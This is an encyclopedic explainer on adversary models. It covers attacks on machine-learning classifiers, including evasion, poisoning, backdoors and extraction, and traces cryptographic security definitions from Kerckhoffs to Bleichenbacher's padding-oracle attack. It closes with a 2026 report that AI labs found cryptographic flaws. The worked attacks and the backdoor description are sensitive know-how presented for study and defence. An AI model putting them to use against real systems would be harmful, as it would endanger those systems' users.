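# Adversary models in security and machine learning: black-box and open-system attackers

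## What an adversary model specifies

An adversary model, or threat model, describes a hypothetical attacker's goals, knowledge, access to the system, and resources. Designers specify it before they claim that a system is secure, and the claim then covers every attacker who fits the description. The practice developed in cryptography. Security researchers also use it for networks and software, and machine learning researchers use it to study how trained models behave under attack.

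A well-known example is the attacker that the computer scientists Danny Dolev and Andrew Yao described in 1983. It attacks protocols, the fixed exchanges of messages by which two computers set up a private connection. *Formal Verification of Permission Voucher* (2024) summarises this attacker as controlling the entire network and able to intercept, block, replay and forge messages. The attacker cannot break the encryption. A proof that a protocol withstands this attacker is therefore a strong result about networks, but it doesn't establish what happens if the encryption is weak.

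### Why "secure" needs a named attacker

Nobody can check whether a system is secure until somebody specifies the attacker. Rogaway (2004) says in *On the Role of Definitions in and Beyond Cryptography* that a definition of security should specify what the attacker may do and when the attacker has succeeded. In their textbook *Introduction to Modern Cryptography* (2023), Jonathan Katz and Yehuda Lindell call a scheme secure if "no adversary of a specified power can achieve a specified break".

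It is hard to specify what counts as a break. Cryptographers settled on defining encryption as secure if no attacker can compute any function of the message from its encrypted form. Weaker definitions allow leaks. Katz and Lindell have often asked students to define secure encryption, and the usual first answer is that no attacker can find the key, but a scheme that ignores the key and sends the message unencrypted meets that definition. The next answer is that no attacker can recover the message, but a scheme could then reveal nine tenths of an employment contract, including the salary, as long as the rest stays hidden. Even if an attacker can't learn any single character, the scheme could still reveal whether the salary exceeds $100,000.

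Proposed defences for learned systems have the same problem. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019), in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, warn that without a threat model, a claimed defence is often either trivially false or impossible to falsify. An attacker without limits can flip bits in the machine's memory or swap the input for a completely different one, which makes the claim trivially false. If the defender can dismiss every successful attack as not the sort intended, no attack can falsify the claim.

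An attack that works 90% of the time under one threat model is not necessarily stronger than one that works 40% of the time under another. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of AI systems that act in the physical world, warns against comparing success rates across different threat models or objectives. Some research areas have no common threat model. *I Stolenly Swear That I Am Up to (No) Good* (2025) looked at research on extraction, which means rebuilding a machine learning model from its answers, and found that the assumed attackers varied greatly from study to study.

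### A spam filter with two features

A learned model is a function with adjustable numbers, called parameters. A training algorithm adjusts the parameters until the function's outputs on a collection of examples, the training data, come close to the right answers. *SoK: Towards the Science of Security and Privacy in Machine Learning* (Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues, 2016) describes most models in these terms. After training, the parameters usually stay fixed and the model runs on new inputs. The numbers that represent an input are its features. A classifier sorts inputs into classes, often by computing a score and converting it into a label such as "spam".

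The following classifier filters messages and is small enough to attack by hand. It takes two numbers from each message, the suspicious words per hundred words (*a*) and the links per hundred words (*b*). It computes the score 3*a* + 4*b* − 10, whose parameters are 3, 4 and −10, and flags the message when the score is positive. A message with *a* = 4 and *b* = 2, written (4, 2), scores 12 + 8 − 10 = 10, so the filter flags it.

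The gradient of the score lists how fast the score rises with each feature. For this filter it is (3, 4) at every message, since one more unit of *a* adds 3 and one more unit of *b* adds 4. Drawn as an arrow, the gradient points in the direction in which the score rises fastest, and its length, √(3² + 4²) = 5, is the rate of increase in that direction. Training algorithms commonly use gradients to calculate how the error changes with the parameters. At a workshop recorded in the National Academies' *Implications of Artificial Intelligence for Cybersecurity* (2019), the Google researcher Nicolas Papernot explained that an attacker can use a similar procedure to calculate how the error changes with the input.

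### Goal, knowledge, access and budget

Much of the literature divides an adversary model into goals, knowledge and capabilities. Carlini and colleagues use this division, as do Duddu, He and colleagues (2026) in *SoK: Colluding Adversaries in Machine Learning Pipelines*. "Capabilities" combines access, which is the parts of the system the attacker can touch, with budget, which is how much the attacker can do there. Separating them gives four parts, all of which apply to the spam filter.

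**Goal.** The spammer wants the filter to deliver (4, 2) or something close to it. Another attacker may want the filter to flag a rival's honest newsletter, or to find out whose mail was in the training data. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, groups such goals into violations of integrity (the system gives wrong outputs), availability (legitimate users cannot get timely service) and privacy (the system leaks information it should protect). A defender may care about only one kind of error. In malware detection, as Carlini and colleagues note, missing a malicious program matters far more than flagging a harmless one.

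**Knowledge.** *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018), which reported attacks on seven defences, lists what a defender might reveal or hide: the architecture (the form of the function, here a weighted sum of two features), the parameters, the training algorithm, the training data, and any randomness in the running system. It recommends assuming in every threat model that the attacker at least knows the architecture and training algorithm and can submit inputs. Carlini and colleagues let a defender keep a small secret if the defender can easily replace it after a leak and no attacker can work it out from the system's answers. A fixed random number added to every score would fail the second condition, because an attacker could find it by subtracting the expected score from the observed one.

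**Access.** *Towards more Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security* (2023) separates what an attacker can see from what an attacker can alter. NIST's list of things to alter or use includes the training data, their labels, the model's parameters, the source code, the inputs at run time, and the query interface (a query is one submitted input and its answer). Research on evasion often assumes, without saying so, that the attacker can set an input's features directly. A spammer, however, can change the features only by changing the message, and has to find wording that produces the desired feature values and still sells the product.

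**Budget.** When the attacker changes an input, the budget is usually a maximum distance ε, called the perturbation budget. The attacker may replace *x* with any *x′* for which D(*x*, *x′*) ≤ ε, where D measures how different the two inputs are. Other budgets limit queries, computing time or the share of training examples the attacker controls. In work on networks of many participants, such as *Adversary-Augmented Simulation for Fairness Evaluation and Defense in Hyperledger Fabric* (2025), the budget can limit how many participants the attacker may take over.

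Cryptography and machine learning treat computing time very differently. Katz and Lindell suggest requiring security against decades of work on a supercomputer, and nearly all of modern cryptography depends on some limit on the attacker's computing time. *Obfuscated Gradients* gives no credit to a defence that only lengthens an attack from one second to ten. Attackers who cooperate can also do more than their separate budgets suggest. In an example from Duddu and colleagues, one attacker queries a model until an altered input succeeds and discards the other answers. A second attacker could use those answers to build a copy of the model, so the two can share the expense of the queries.

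### Black-box, grey-box and open-system access

A black-box attacker can submit inputs and see outputs, but cannot see how the system produces them. An open-system attacker, called "white-box" in most of the literature, has the full description of the system, which for a learned model means its architecture and parameters. Grey-box access is anything in between. In the spam filter example, the black-box attacker sends messages and learns which ones arrive, the grey-box attacker might also know that the score is a weighted sum of *a* and *b*, and the open-system attacker knows the numbers 3, 4 and −10. *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* (2025) adds a "no-box" attacker, who cannot even submit inputs.

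Definitions of black-box, grey-box and white-box access vary. NIST counts an attacker as black-box even if each query returns the model's confidence along with its label. In *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) classify access to log-probabilities as grey-box, which express a language model's confidence in each possible next piece of text. A result about "black-box attackers" is therefore hard to interpret without knowing what the queries return. Charnock and colleagues also separate access to a model from information about it, since a tester might have every parameter but know nothing about the training data. NIST's definition of white-box includes the training data, unlike the one used here.

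A system that withstands open-system attackers also withstands black-box attackers with the same goal and budget, as Carlini and colleagues point out, but the converse is not true. Attackers can also gain more access after a system is released. *A Marauder's Map of Security and Privacy in Machine Learning* (Papernot, 2018) describes how an insider can leak the model, or someone can reverse-engineer it on a device that runs it or build a working substitute from its outputs.

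For the open-system attacker the spam filter presents no search problem. Moving a message by a distance *d* lowers the score by at most 5*d*, and only a move straight against the gradient achieves that much. The score of (4, 2) is 10, so the shortest escape has length 10/5 = 2. Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard (2015), in *DeepFool*, give the general formula for a classifier with weights *w* and score *f*(*x*):

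*r* = −*f*(*x*) *w* / ‖*w*‖²

Here ‖*w*‖ is the length of the weight vector, and *r* is the perpendicular vector from the message to the boundary where the score is zero. For the filter, *r* = −(10/25)(3, 4) = (−1.2, −1.6), which moves the message to (2.8, 0.4). Its new score is 8.4 + 1.6 − 10 = 0, which is not positive, so the filter lets it through. An attacker who can only query the same filter has to find that direction by sending trial messages.

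The answer 2 depends on measuring changes by straight-line distance. If the budget instead caps the largest change to any single feature, the attacker must lower each feature by 10/7, or about 1.43. If the budget caps the sum of the changes, the formula gives a reduction of 2.5 in *b* alone, which would leave the message with an impossible minus half a link per hundred words. The smallest change that produces a possible message removes every link and lowers *a* by two thirds, for a total of about 2.67. None of these figures is more correct than the others, and a claim that the filter "withstands changes of size 1.5" is true for straight-line distance and for the sum of the changes, but false for the largest single change.

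### Evasion and poisoning

All of this is evasion, in which the attacker leaves the trained model as it is and changes an input so that the model misclassifies it. Poisoning happens earlier, when the attacker inserts or alters training examples so that training produces a different model. If a spammer adds enough misleading messages to the training data to move the constant in the filter's score from −10 to −20, the message (4, 2) scores exactly 0 and gets through unchanged, as does every other message whose old score was 10 or less.

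Evasion and poisoning call for different adversary models. For evasion, the natural budget is the size of the change to one message. For poisoning, it is the share of the training data that the attacker controls. The adversary model for poisoning must also state whether the attacker chooses the labels or only the content, a limit that NIST lists separately. A backdoor usually requires control at both stages, because the attacker trains a hidden pattern into the machine learning model and later puts the same pattern into an input to set it off. Both evasion and poisoning violate the ordinary machine learning assumption that the data in use will come from the same source as the training data. Papernot and colleagues trace most attacks to an attacker who breaks that match, either in training or in use.

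Other attacks are meant to gain information without changing the model or anyone's mail. In extraction, the attacker tries to copy the model, and in membership inference, the attacker tries to determine whether a given record was in its training data. The attacker's budget is usually a limit on the number of queries.

### Proof and test

A proof of security covers every attacker in the stated class, including those with methods nobody has thought of yet, while a test shows only that the attacks tried have failed. Under what Katz and Lindell call the arbitrary adversary principle, a security definition may limit what attackers are able to do but may not assume they will use a particular strategy.

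Suppose a tester who does not know the filter's parameters tries changes of length 2.01 in ten random directions from (4, 2). Only about 3% of directions lead to an escape at that length, so all ten attempts fail about 72% of the time, and the tester reports that the filter is robust. The open-system attacker, who knows the parameters, succeeds on the first attempt. The bound of 5*d* rules out an escape by any change shorter than 2, in any direction, and later work on certificates extends such guarantees to neural networks. Random testing is much less likely to find rarer failures. Carlini and colleagues consider a system that fails one time in a billion, for which a million random trials have just under a 0.1% chance of finding the failure.

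Better tests use an adaptive attacker, one who knows the defence and designs the attack against it. Carlini and colleagues see very little value in non-adaptive tests, because researchers tuned the existing attacks to earlier defences, and those attacks may fail on a new defence for reasons unrelated to security. Even a good adaptive test can show only that the attacks people tried have failed. According to Rogaway, cryptographers had no better evidence than this before 1982, when they relied on smart people having looked for an attack without finding one.

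NIST says that defences in machine learning are still largely adopted because they appear to work, and contrasts this with the formal proofs of cryptography. The contrast is fair, but NIST overstates it by suggesting that modern cryptography often has proofs that need no limit on the attacker's computing power. Katz and Lindell say that most modern schemes cannot be proved secure unconditionally. Cryptographers usually prove that breaking the scheme would also refute a precisely stated assumption that people have studied for years.

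A proof also covers only the attacks that its adversary model allows. Attackers could work out the keys of some provably secure encryption schemes running on smart cards by measuring how the cards' power consumption varied. Katz and Lindell find no fault in the proofs or the security definition. The definition did not give the attacker access to the power supply, which people holding the cards had.

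## From secret keys to security games, 1883–1998

In the late nineteenth century, armies sent orders by telegraph and needed ciphers that ordinary officers could use in the field. In *La cryptographie militaire* (1883), the Dutch linguist August Kerckhoffs listed six requirements for such a cipher. One, still in daily use, calls for a system that needs no secrecy and "can be stolen by the enemy without causing trouble" (translated by Petitcolas, 2023, in *Kerckhoffs’ Principle*). Another is that users must be able to remember the key without notes and change it easily. Together, these two requirements leave the key as the only secret.

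Kerckhoffs's principle is practical because keys are easier to replace than methods. If the enemy captures a key, the correspondents pick another. If security depends on a secret method and the enemy captures that, somebody has to invent a new one and retrain every clerk. Petitcolas extends the point to any security system, arguing that each secret is a place where the system can break, so designers should have few secrets and make them easy to replace. Under Kerckhoffs's principle, designers may still keep a cipher secret, but they can't rely on the enemy not knowing it.

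In *Communication Theory of Secrecy Systems* (1949), the American mathematician Claude Shannon also assumed that the attacker knows which cipher is in use. Real codebreakers often don't know this, but Shannon argued that designers must expect the enemy to find out eventually. He added that a secret choice of cipher can be treated as part of the key. If the sender may be using any of three ciphers, the attacker has three times as many possibilities to consider, which adds about 1.6 bits to the key.

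### Perfect secrecy and its price

Shannon asked what a cipher could achieve against an enemy with unlimited time and manpower. He called a cipher perfectly secret if intercepting a ciphertext *c* (the encrypted message) does not change the probability the enemy assigns to any possible message *m*. That is, P(*m* | *c*) = P(*m*) for every *m* and *c*.

The one-time pad meets this definition. The message *m* is a string of *n* bits, and the key *k* is a string of *n* random bits. The ciphertext is *c* = *m* ⊕ *k*, where ⊕ adds the two strings bit by bit without carrying, so 1 ⊕ 1 = 0. The receiver adds the same key to *c* to recover *m*.

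For the proof, fix any message *m* and any ciphertext *c*. Exactly one key turns *m* into *c*, namely *m* ⊕ *c*, and the sender picks that key with probability 1/2ⁿ. So P(*c* | *m*) = 1/2ⁿ whatever the message was, and the overall probability P(*c*) is 1/2ⁿ as well. Bayes' theorem then gives

P(*m* | *c*) = P(*m*) · P(*c* | *m*) / P(*c*) = P(*m*).

This argument holds even if the attacker has unlimited computing power. Trying all 2ⁿ keys produces every possible *n*-bit message exactly once, with nothing to indicate which one the sender meant.

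Perfect secrecy requires a key at least as long as the message. Any ciphertext that can occur must be a possible encryption of every message, and each message must need a different key to produce it, because otherwise the receiver could not decrypt. There must therefore be at least as many keys as messages. A gigabyte of mail needs a gigabyte of key, which the two sides have to exchange safely beforehand. They cannot reuse the key, since adding two ciphertexts made with the same key cancels it and leaves *m*₁ ⊕ *m*₂. Soviet pad makers duplicated some of their pages in the 1940s, and American codebreakers used the duplicates to read parts of about 3,000 messages.

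Shannon thought perfect systems were suitable for the highest levels of command, or for cases with very few possible messages. A single bit of key is enough to encrypt a "yes" or "no" answer. Under one key, "yes" becomes 0 and "no" becomes 1, and under the other key they swap.

That small cipher also shows that perfect secrecy does not prevent tampering. Shannon's enemy only listens. An enemy who can alter the transmission can flip the bit without knowing whether it means "yes" or "no", and the receiver will read the opposite answer.

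### From certainty to work

Perfect secrecy is impractical for most users, so the last part of Shannon's paper covers ciphers that an enemy could break in principle but only with a great deal of work. The number of keys is a poor measure of that work. A substitution cipher, which consistently replaces each letter of the alphabet with another, has 26! keys, about 4 × 10²⁶. A machine that tested a million keys a second would need some six trillion years on average to find the right one. (Shannon gives three trillion because he took 26! to be half its true value.) Yet people solve such ciphers by hand, and he estimated that about thirty letters of English are enough to determine the solution. They guess part of the key at a time and check it against letter frequencies. If each check halved the remaining keys, about 88 checks would be enough.

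A designer therefore has to worry about every method of attack, including those nobody has thought of. Shannon observed that many ciphers had resisted all the known methods and then been broken by new ones. In a footnote he described this as a two-move game in which the designer chooses a cipher and the codebreaker, knowing the choice, picks the best method against it. He suggested building a cipher so that breaking it would require solving "some problem known to be laborious", but he could not make this idea precise enough for theorems, and doing so took another thirty-three years.

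Meanwhile, cryptographers classified attackers by what they could obtain. The usual list runs from weakest to strongest. "Plaintext" means the unencrypted message.

| Attack | What the attacker has | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Ciphertext-only | Intercepted ciphertexts | Counting letters in a substitution cipher |
| Known-plaintext | Some messages together with their ciphertexts | Bletchley Park's "cribs", guessed passages in German Enigma messages |
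| Chosen-plaintext | Ciphertexts of messages the attacker picked | In 1942 the US Navy had Midway report a water shortage in clear, then saw Japanese messages report that "AF" was short of water |
| Chosen-ciphertext | Decryptions of ciphertexts the attacker picked | A server that reveals something about whatever it decrypts |

Attackers in the last two rows may also be adaptive, meaning that they choose each request after seeing the answers to earlier ones. "Adaptive" has a broader meaning in tests of machine learning defences.

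Shannon had already proposed what he called an acid test, which asks how hard it is to find the key from a small sample of message and matching ciphertext. This corresponds to the known-plaintext row. He chose it because codebreakers can nearly always guess some words of the message.

### Public keys and the yes-or-no message

In 1976 Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman proposed encryption with two keys. Anyone can encrypt with the public key, but only the owner of the private key can decrypt. Since attackers can also use the public key to encrypt any message they choose, the weakest attacker worth considering becomes a chosen-plaintext attacker.

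The best-known early scheme was RSA, which Ronald Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman designed in 1977. The public key consists of an exponent *e* and a number *n* that is the product of two secret primes. The ciphertext of a message *m* is the remainder when *m*ᵉ is divided by *n*. In a toy version, *n* = 3233, *e* = 17, and the only possible messages are "yes", written as 2, and "no", written as 3. An eavesdropper who intercepts the ciphertext 1752 can read it without the private key by encrypting both messages with the public key. "Yes" gives 1752 and "no" gives 1211, so the message was "yes". The attack also works at realistic key sizes, because it doesn't require inverting RSA.

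Shafi Goldwasser and Silvio Micali, then students at Berkeley, built their theory around failures of this kind. *Probabilistic Encryption & How To Play Mental Poker* (1982) compares such schemes to a handkerchief over the face, which hides a person's identity from strangers but not from the person's mother, and leaves height and hair colour visible to everyone. Similarly, a function that is hard to invert in general may be easy to invert on English sentences, or may give away part of the message. Partial leaks mattered for the problem in the paper's title, playing poker by telephone with encrypted cards, because the game is ruined if a player learns even the colour of a card.

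A scheme could have a security proof and still be vulnerable to the first danger. Michael Rabin had proposed encrypting *m* as the remainder of *m*² on division by *n*, and had shown that anyone who can undo this can also find the prime factors of *n*. For example, if *n* = 77, squaring 10 gives 100, which leaves a remainder of 23. Modulo 77, 23 has four square roots (10, 67, 45 and 32). A codebreaker asked for a square root of 23 can't know which one you started from, so half the time the answer is 45 or 32. If it is 45, you can subtract 10 to get 35, which shares the prime factor 7 with 77. An argument like this, which turns an attacker into a solver for a problem believed hard, is called a reduction.

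Goldwasser and Micali (1984), in *Probabilistic Encryption*, pointed out that the reduction fails if the codebreaker can recover only real messages and real messages are rare among all numbers. Such a codebreaker has no answer when given the square of a random number, and when given the square of a real message it returns the same message, which reveals no factor. A method of reading all encrypted English messages might therefore exist without providing a way to factor.

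### Security as a game

Their remedy had two parts, a scheme that uses fresh randomness for every message and a definition that names an attacker. In the definition of Goldwasser and Micali the attacker is a "passive line-tapper" who knows the encryption method and how likely each message is. One program, the message-finder, looks for two messages whose encryptions another program, the line-tapper, can tell apart. The scheme is secure if no efficient pair of programs succeeds. Textbooks now usually present this as a single attacker's exchange with a challenger:

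1. The challenger generates a public and a private key and gives the attacker the public one.
2. The attacker chooses two messages of equal length, *m*₀ and *m*₁.
3. The challenger tosses a fair coin, encrypts one of the two messages accordingly, and returns the ciphertext.
4. The attacker computes for as long as the budget allows, encrypting anything that might help, and then guesses which message it was.

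A random guess wins half the time, so the attacker's advantage is 2 × P(win) − 1. It is 0 for guessing and 1 for an attacker who always wins. The toy RSA attacker chooses "yes" and "no" in step 2, encrypts both, compares the results with the ciphertext it was given, and wins every time. The same attack works against every public-key scheme that always encrypts a given message to the same ciphertext.

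This game differs from Shannon's setting by limiting the attacker's computation. An attacker is efficient if its running time grows no faster than some polynomial in the key length, and the scheme is secure if every efficient attacker's advantage shrinks faster than one over any polynomial in the key length.

The attacker chooses both messages so that the game covers every case in which an attacker has already narrowed down the possibilities, as with "yes" and "no". Goldwasser and Micali called a scheme semantically secure if whatever an eavesdropper can compute about a message from its ciphertext, the eavesdropper could have computed without it. If 70% of messages are "yes", for example, anyone can guess right 70% of the time, and semantic security means that no efficient attacker does noticeably better after seeing the ciphertext. Goldwasser and Micali proved that any scheme that is secure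 in the two-message game is semantically secure, which makes the game's definition of security a version of Shannon's perfect secrecy for attackers with limited computing power.

Their scheme encrypts one bit at a time. A number is a square modulo *n* if it is the remainder of some *x*² on division by *n*. The public key is *n* together with a non-square *y*, chosen so that the standard quick test does not reveal that it is a non-square. The sender picks a random *x* for each bit and sends *x*² modulo *n* for a 0 or *y* · *x*² modulo *n* for a 1. With *n* = 77 and *y* = 6, a 0 might become 25 or 23, and a 1 might become 73 or 61. The receiver, who knows that 7 divides 77, takes the remainder modulo 7 and reads a 0 if it is 1, 2 or 4, the squares modulo 7, and a 1 otherwise. Nobody has published an efficient way to tell the two cases apart for large *n* without knowing its factors. The ciphertext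 is much longer than the message because each bit becomes a number as long as *n*.

The proof is again a reduction. If an attacker answers "first message" 50 percentage points more often for one 100-bit message than for another, changing one message into the other a bit at a time takes at most 100 steps. At least one of those single-bit changes must therefore shift how often the attacker gives that answer by 0.5 percentage points or more. Anyone with access to the attacker can use that shift to tell squares from non-squares better than chance. The attacker's success shrinks a hundredfold in the process, a kind of loss that later caused dispute.

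### ElGamal encryption against a listener

A scheme that Taher Elgamal published in 1985 is far more compact, and it shows how much security depends on the attacker. It works with powers of a number *g* modulo a prime. In a small example with the prime 23 and *g* = 2, the powers of 2 run through eleven values (1, 2, 4, 8, 16, 9, 18, 13, 3, 6, 12) and then repeat.

The receiver picks a secret *a* and publishes *A* = *g*ᵃ. With *a* = 6, *A* is 18. To encrypt a message *M* from the list of eleven, the sender picks a fresh random *b* and sends the pair (*g*ᵇ, *M* · *A*ᵇ). With *b* = 4 and *M* = 3, the first number is 16 and *A*ᵇ is 4, so the ciphertext is (16, 12). The receiver raises the first number to the power *a*, which gives *g*ᵃᵇ = 4 again, and divides 12 by it to get 3.

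The number *g*ᵃᵇ masks the message much as a one-time pad does, as LibreTexts' *ElGamal Encryption* explains. The mask isn't truly random, though, because *g*ᵃ and *g*ᵇ determine it. Security rests on the decisional Diffie–Hellman assumption that no efficient algorithm can tell *g*ᵃᵇ from a random power of *g*, even when given *g*ᵃ and *g*ᵇ. An algorithm's advantage is the difference between how often it outputs "real" when it is also given *g*ᵃᵇ and how often it does so when it is given a random power of *g* instead.

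Suppose an attacker wins the chosen-plaintext game against ElGamal with advantage *d*. A solver for the Diffie–Hellman problem can use that attacker as follows.

1. The solver receives *g*ᵃ, *g*ᵇ and a third number *Z*, and has to say whether *Z* is *g*ᵃᵇ or random.
2. It gives *g*ᵃ to the attacker as the public key, and the attacker chooses *m*₀ and *m*₁.
3. It tosses a coin to select one of them, multiplies that message by *Z*, and sends the pair (*g*ᵇ, *Z* · *m*).
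4. If the attacker guesses the coin correctly, the solver answers "real". Otherwise it answers "random".

When *Z* is *g*ᵃᵇ, the attacker receives a genuine ElGamal ciphertext and guesses correctly with probability (1 + *d*)/2. When *Z* is random, *Z* · *m* is equally likely to be any power of *g*, whatever the message, so the attacker is right exactly half the time. The solver therefore answers "real" with probability (1 + *d*)/2 in the first case and 1/2 in the second, which gives it an advantage of *d*/2. For example, an attacker with advantage 0.1 yields a solver with advantage 0.05 that runs in practically the same time. If no efficient solver has an advantage above some tiny δ, then no efficient attacker has an advantage above 2δ.

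The messages must come from the eleven numbers on the list, which are exactly the squares modulo 23, because anyone can check whether a number is a square by raising it to the 11th power. Squares give 1 and all other non-zero numbers give 22. If the scheme also accepted 5, which is not a square, an attacker could choose 3 and 5 in the game and tell which one was encrypted by testing the second half of the ciphertext, because multiplying by the mask never turns a non-square into a square. Goldwasser and Micali had warned of the same leak in 1982. When *g* generates all the non-zero remainders, the last bit of *x* is easy to compute from *g*ˣ, even if the rest of *x* is hard to find.

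### The same scheme against an attacker who can ask for decryptions

In the chosen-ciphertext game, the attacker may also send ciphertexts to the challenger and receive their decryptions. The attacker may not submit the challenge ciphertext, since that would make the game trivial. In 1990, Moni Naor and Moti Yung studied a version in which the decryptions stop once the challenge arrives. It is called the "lunchtime attack", after an employee who leaves a computer unlocked over lunch. In 1991, Charles Rackoff and Daniel Simon let the attacker keep requesting decryptions after the challenge, and this adaptive version is harder for an encryption scheme to withstand.

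An attacker can win this game against ElGamal with one decryption request. Suppose the challenge is (16, 12). The attacker doubles the second number, which gives 24, or 1 modulo 23, and asks for the decryption of (16, 1). The challenger must answer because this is a different ciphertext. The mask is still 4, so the challenger divides 1 by 4 and returns 6, because 4 × 6 = 24, which is 1 modulo 23. This is twice the message, so the message was 3. The attacker wins every time, with advantage 1, using only simple arithmetic. This does not contradict the proof about the listener, who never receives a decryption.

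An attacker can exploit such changes even without seeing any decryption. For example, a bidder in a sealed auction who intercepts a rival's ElGamal ciphertext can double the encrypted bid without knowing its value.

Rabin's scheme fares even worse against a chosen-ciphertext attacker, because the proof that had seemed the best possible evidence for its security also shows how to break it. The proof shows that anyone who can get square roots on request can factor the modulus, and a chosen-ciphertext attacker can get them by requesting decryptions. With a modulus of 77, for example, the attacker squares 10 to get 23 and asks for the decryption of 23. With luck the answer is 45, which lets the attacker factor 77 and recover the private key.

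For most of the 1990s, many practitioners considered this attacker to be of only theoretical interest, since they saw no reason anyone would decrypt messages for an enemy. Provably secure schemes existed, but *Lecture 9* (Katz, Staub and colleagues, 2004) describes them as impractical because they relied on general-purpose zero-knowledge proofs, which convince a verifier that a statement is true without revealing why.

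### Bleichenbacher's million messages

Daniel Bleichenbacher of Bell Labs answered the question in 1998 with an attack on SSL, the protocol that then protected web shopping. A browser chose a secret for the session, encrypted it with the server's RSA key, and sent it over. To avoid the yes-or-no problem, the browser added random padding before encryption, following the PKCS #1 standard. A correctly padded message began with the bytes 0 and 2, followed by random non-zero bytes, a zero byte, and then the secret. After decrypting, many servers checked the padding and returned an error message if it was wrong.

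That error message acted as a limited decryption service. Like the spam filter under black-box attack, it gave one bit per query, accept or reject. Bleichenbacher's attacker starts from a recorded ciphertext *c* of an unknown padded message *m*. RSA has the same weakness as ElGamal, since multiplying *c* by *s*ᵉ produces a ciphertext of *m* · *s*. The attacker tries one *s* after another. Nearly all of the products decrypt to garbage, but once in tens of thousands of tries the result starts with 0 and 2 and the server accepts it. The attacker now knows that *m* · *s*, reduced modulo *n*, lies in a narrow range, which rules out most values of *m*. Further accepted values of *s* rule out more until one candidate is left. For typical keys of the time, the whole attack took about a million queries, after which the attacker could read the recorded session.

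So chosen-ciphertext attacks had been possible on the internet all along, and a proof of security against eavesdroppers did not cover them. Later in 1998, a new version of PKCS #1 recommended OAEP, a padding scheme that Mihir Bellare and Phillip Rogaway had designed in 1994 to resist such attacks. At the conference where Bleichenbacher presented his attack, Ronald Cramer and Victor Shoup presented a practical relative of ElGamal that Katz and colleagues describe as provably secure against adaptive chosen-ciphertext attacks. Its ciphertexts include a check value, and the receiver rejects any ciphertext that fails the check. From then on, designers of general-purpose public-key encryption aimed for security against adaptive chosen-ciphertext attackers.

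Many existing servers kept the old padding for compatibility and tried to make all their error responses look alike. In 2017, Hanno Böck, Juraj Somorovsky and Craig Young found that this had often failed and that variants of the attack still worked against 27 of the 100 most popular web domains.

### The attacker who owns the network

The games so far concern a single encryption scheme. Dolev and Yao's 1983 model is for studying protocols built from such schemes. Its attacker controls the network but cannot decrypt a message without the right key. The attacker can also be an ordinary user who has a key and whom other users trust.

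In one of their examples, that attacker reads a secret message without breaking any encryption. Alice encrypts a message *M* with Bob's public key and sends it to him with her name attached unencrypted. Bob confirms receipt by sending *M* back encrypted with Alice's public key. Mallory, the attacker, intercepts Alice's message, replaces her name with his own, and forwards it to Bob. Bob then sends the confirmation to Mallory, encrypted with Mallory's public key, and Mallory decrypts it to read *M*. Encrypting the sender's name together with *M* stops this attack.

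Because the model reduces cryptography to a few rules about who can decrypt which messages, a computer can search through the possible attacks. In 1978 Roger Needham and Michael Schroeder published a protocol by which two parties could establish each other's identity. In 1995 Gavin Lowe reported that a dishonest participant could use it to pose as someone else. He then used an automatic checker to examine the flaw and test a repair.

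Because of this simplification, a protocol can pass every Dolev–Yao check and still fail in use if its encryption is malleable. ElGamal encryption, for example, lets an outsider change the message inside a ciphertext. Results that extend Dolev–Yao checks to real encryption typically require the encryption to withstand chosen-ciphertext attackers. In 2006 Blanchet and Pointcheval tried to bypass the Dolev–Yao model by automating proofs directly in security games, where attackers are arbitrary efficient programs and the hardness assumptions are the usual ones.

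### What a conditional proof is worth

By the early 2000s, journals expected a new scheme to come with a proof. Neal Koblitz, who had co-invented elliptic-curve cryptography, and Alfred Menezes criticized this expectation in *Another Look at "Provable Security"* (2004). They argued that the theorem-and-proof style of pure mathematics often had limited relevance to cryptography and led to misleading papers. Such a proof shows that one problem is about as hard as another, but "provably secure" sounds like a guarantee to a layperson.

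OAEP was an awkward case for the defenders. In 2001, Shoup showed that its proof, which had stood for seven years and helped get it into standards, didn't establish security against adaptive chosen-ciphertext attackers for every suitable encryption function. Other cryptographers soon proved security for RSA, the case that mattered in practice, but with a weaker numerical guarantee.

Critics also questioned how strong such guarantees were. Suppose the best algorithm for the hard problem needs 2⁸⁰ steps, and the reduction loses a factor of 2³⁰, perhaps because it has to guess which of a billion ciphertexts the attacker will break. The theorem then rules out only attackers who take fewer than 2⁵⁰ steps. At a billion steps a second, 2⁸⁰ steps take 38 million years and 2⁵⁰ take thirteen days. Both cases count as secure under the usual definition, which describes only what happens as keys grow.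 Koblitz and Menezes complained that authors proved loose theorems and then recommended key sizes as if there were no loss.

Oded Goldreich, one of the founders of the theory, replied in *On Post-Modern Cryptography* (2006) that it felt ridiculous to have to answer such a claim, and accused the two of misunderstanding what theoretical research is for. Other defenders argued, more usefully, that a mistaken proof is a reason to check proofs, and that nobody could have located the gap in OAEP without a definition and an argument. Bellare and Rogaway had also been urging authors since the 1990s to state exactly how much each reduction loses, so that users could choose longer keys.

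I think the critics were right about the numbers and the defenders were right about the method, and practice since then has largely followed that division.

Concrete bounds and machine-checked proofs are now common. Shoup (2006), in *Sequences of Games*, recommends splitting a proof into a series of games, each differing from the last by one small change, because proofs can otherwise become "so messy, complicated, and subtle as to be nearly impossible to verify". Nowak (2007), in *A Framework for Game-Based Security Proofs*, put the proof that ElGamal is secure against chosen-plaintext attacks into this form and checked it with a proof assistant.

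A machine-checked proof shows that a theorem follows from its assumptions, but it doesn't show that the assumptions are true or that the theorem describes the right attacker. According to *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026), human experts often still have to check the statement's formulation.

### When an assumption gives way

That last limit became a public issue in December 2026. In a joint statement, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) reported that, while testing unreleased AI models, each had independently found flaws in cryptographic methods now used online. The flaws are in the underlying mathematics and were there from the start. The companies see no immediate threat to the public, and CyberScoop's *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no ‘immediate threat’* (2026) took the statement as a strong sign that no general collapse is imminent. Constantin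 (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic say cryptography flaws 'have always existed'*, says the findings prompted a warning from the US National Security Agency a few days earlier.

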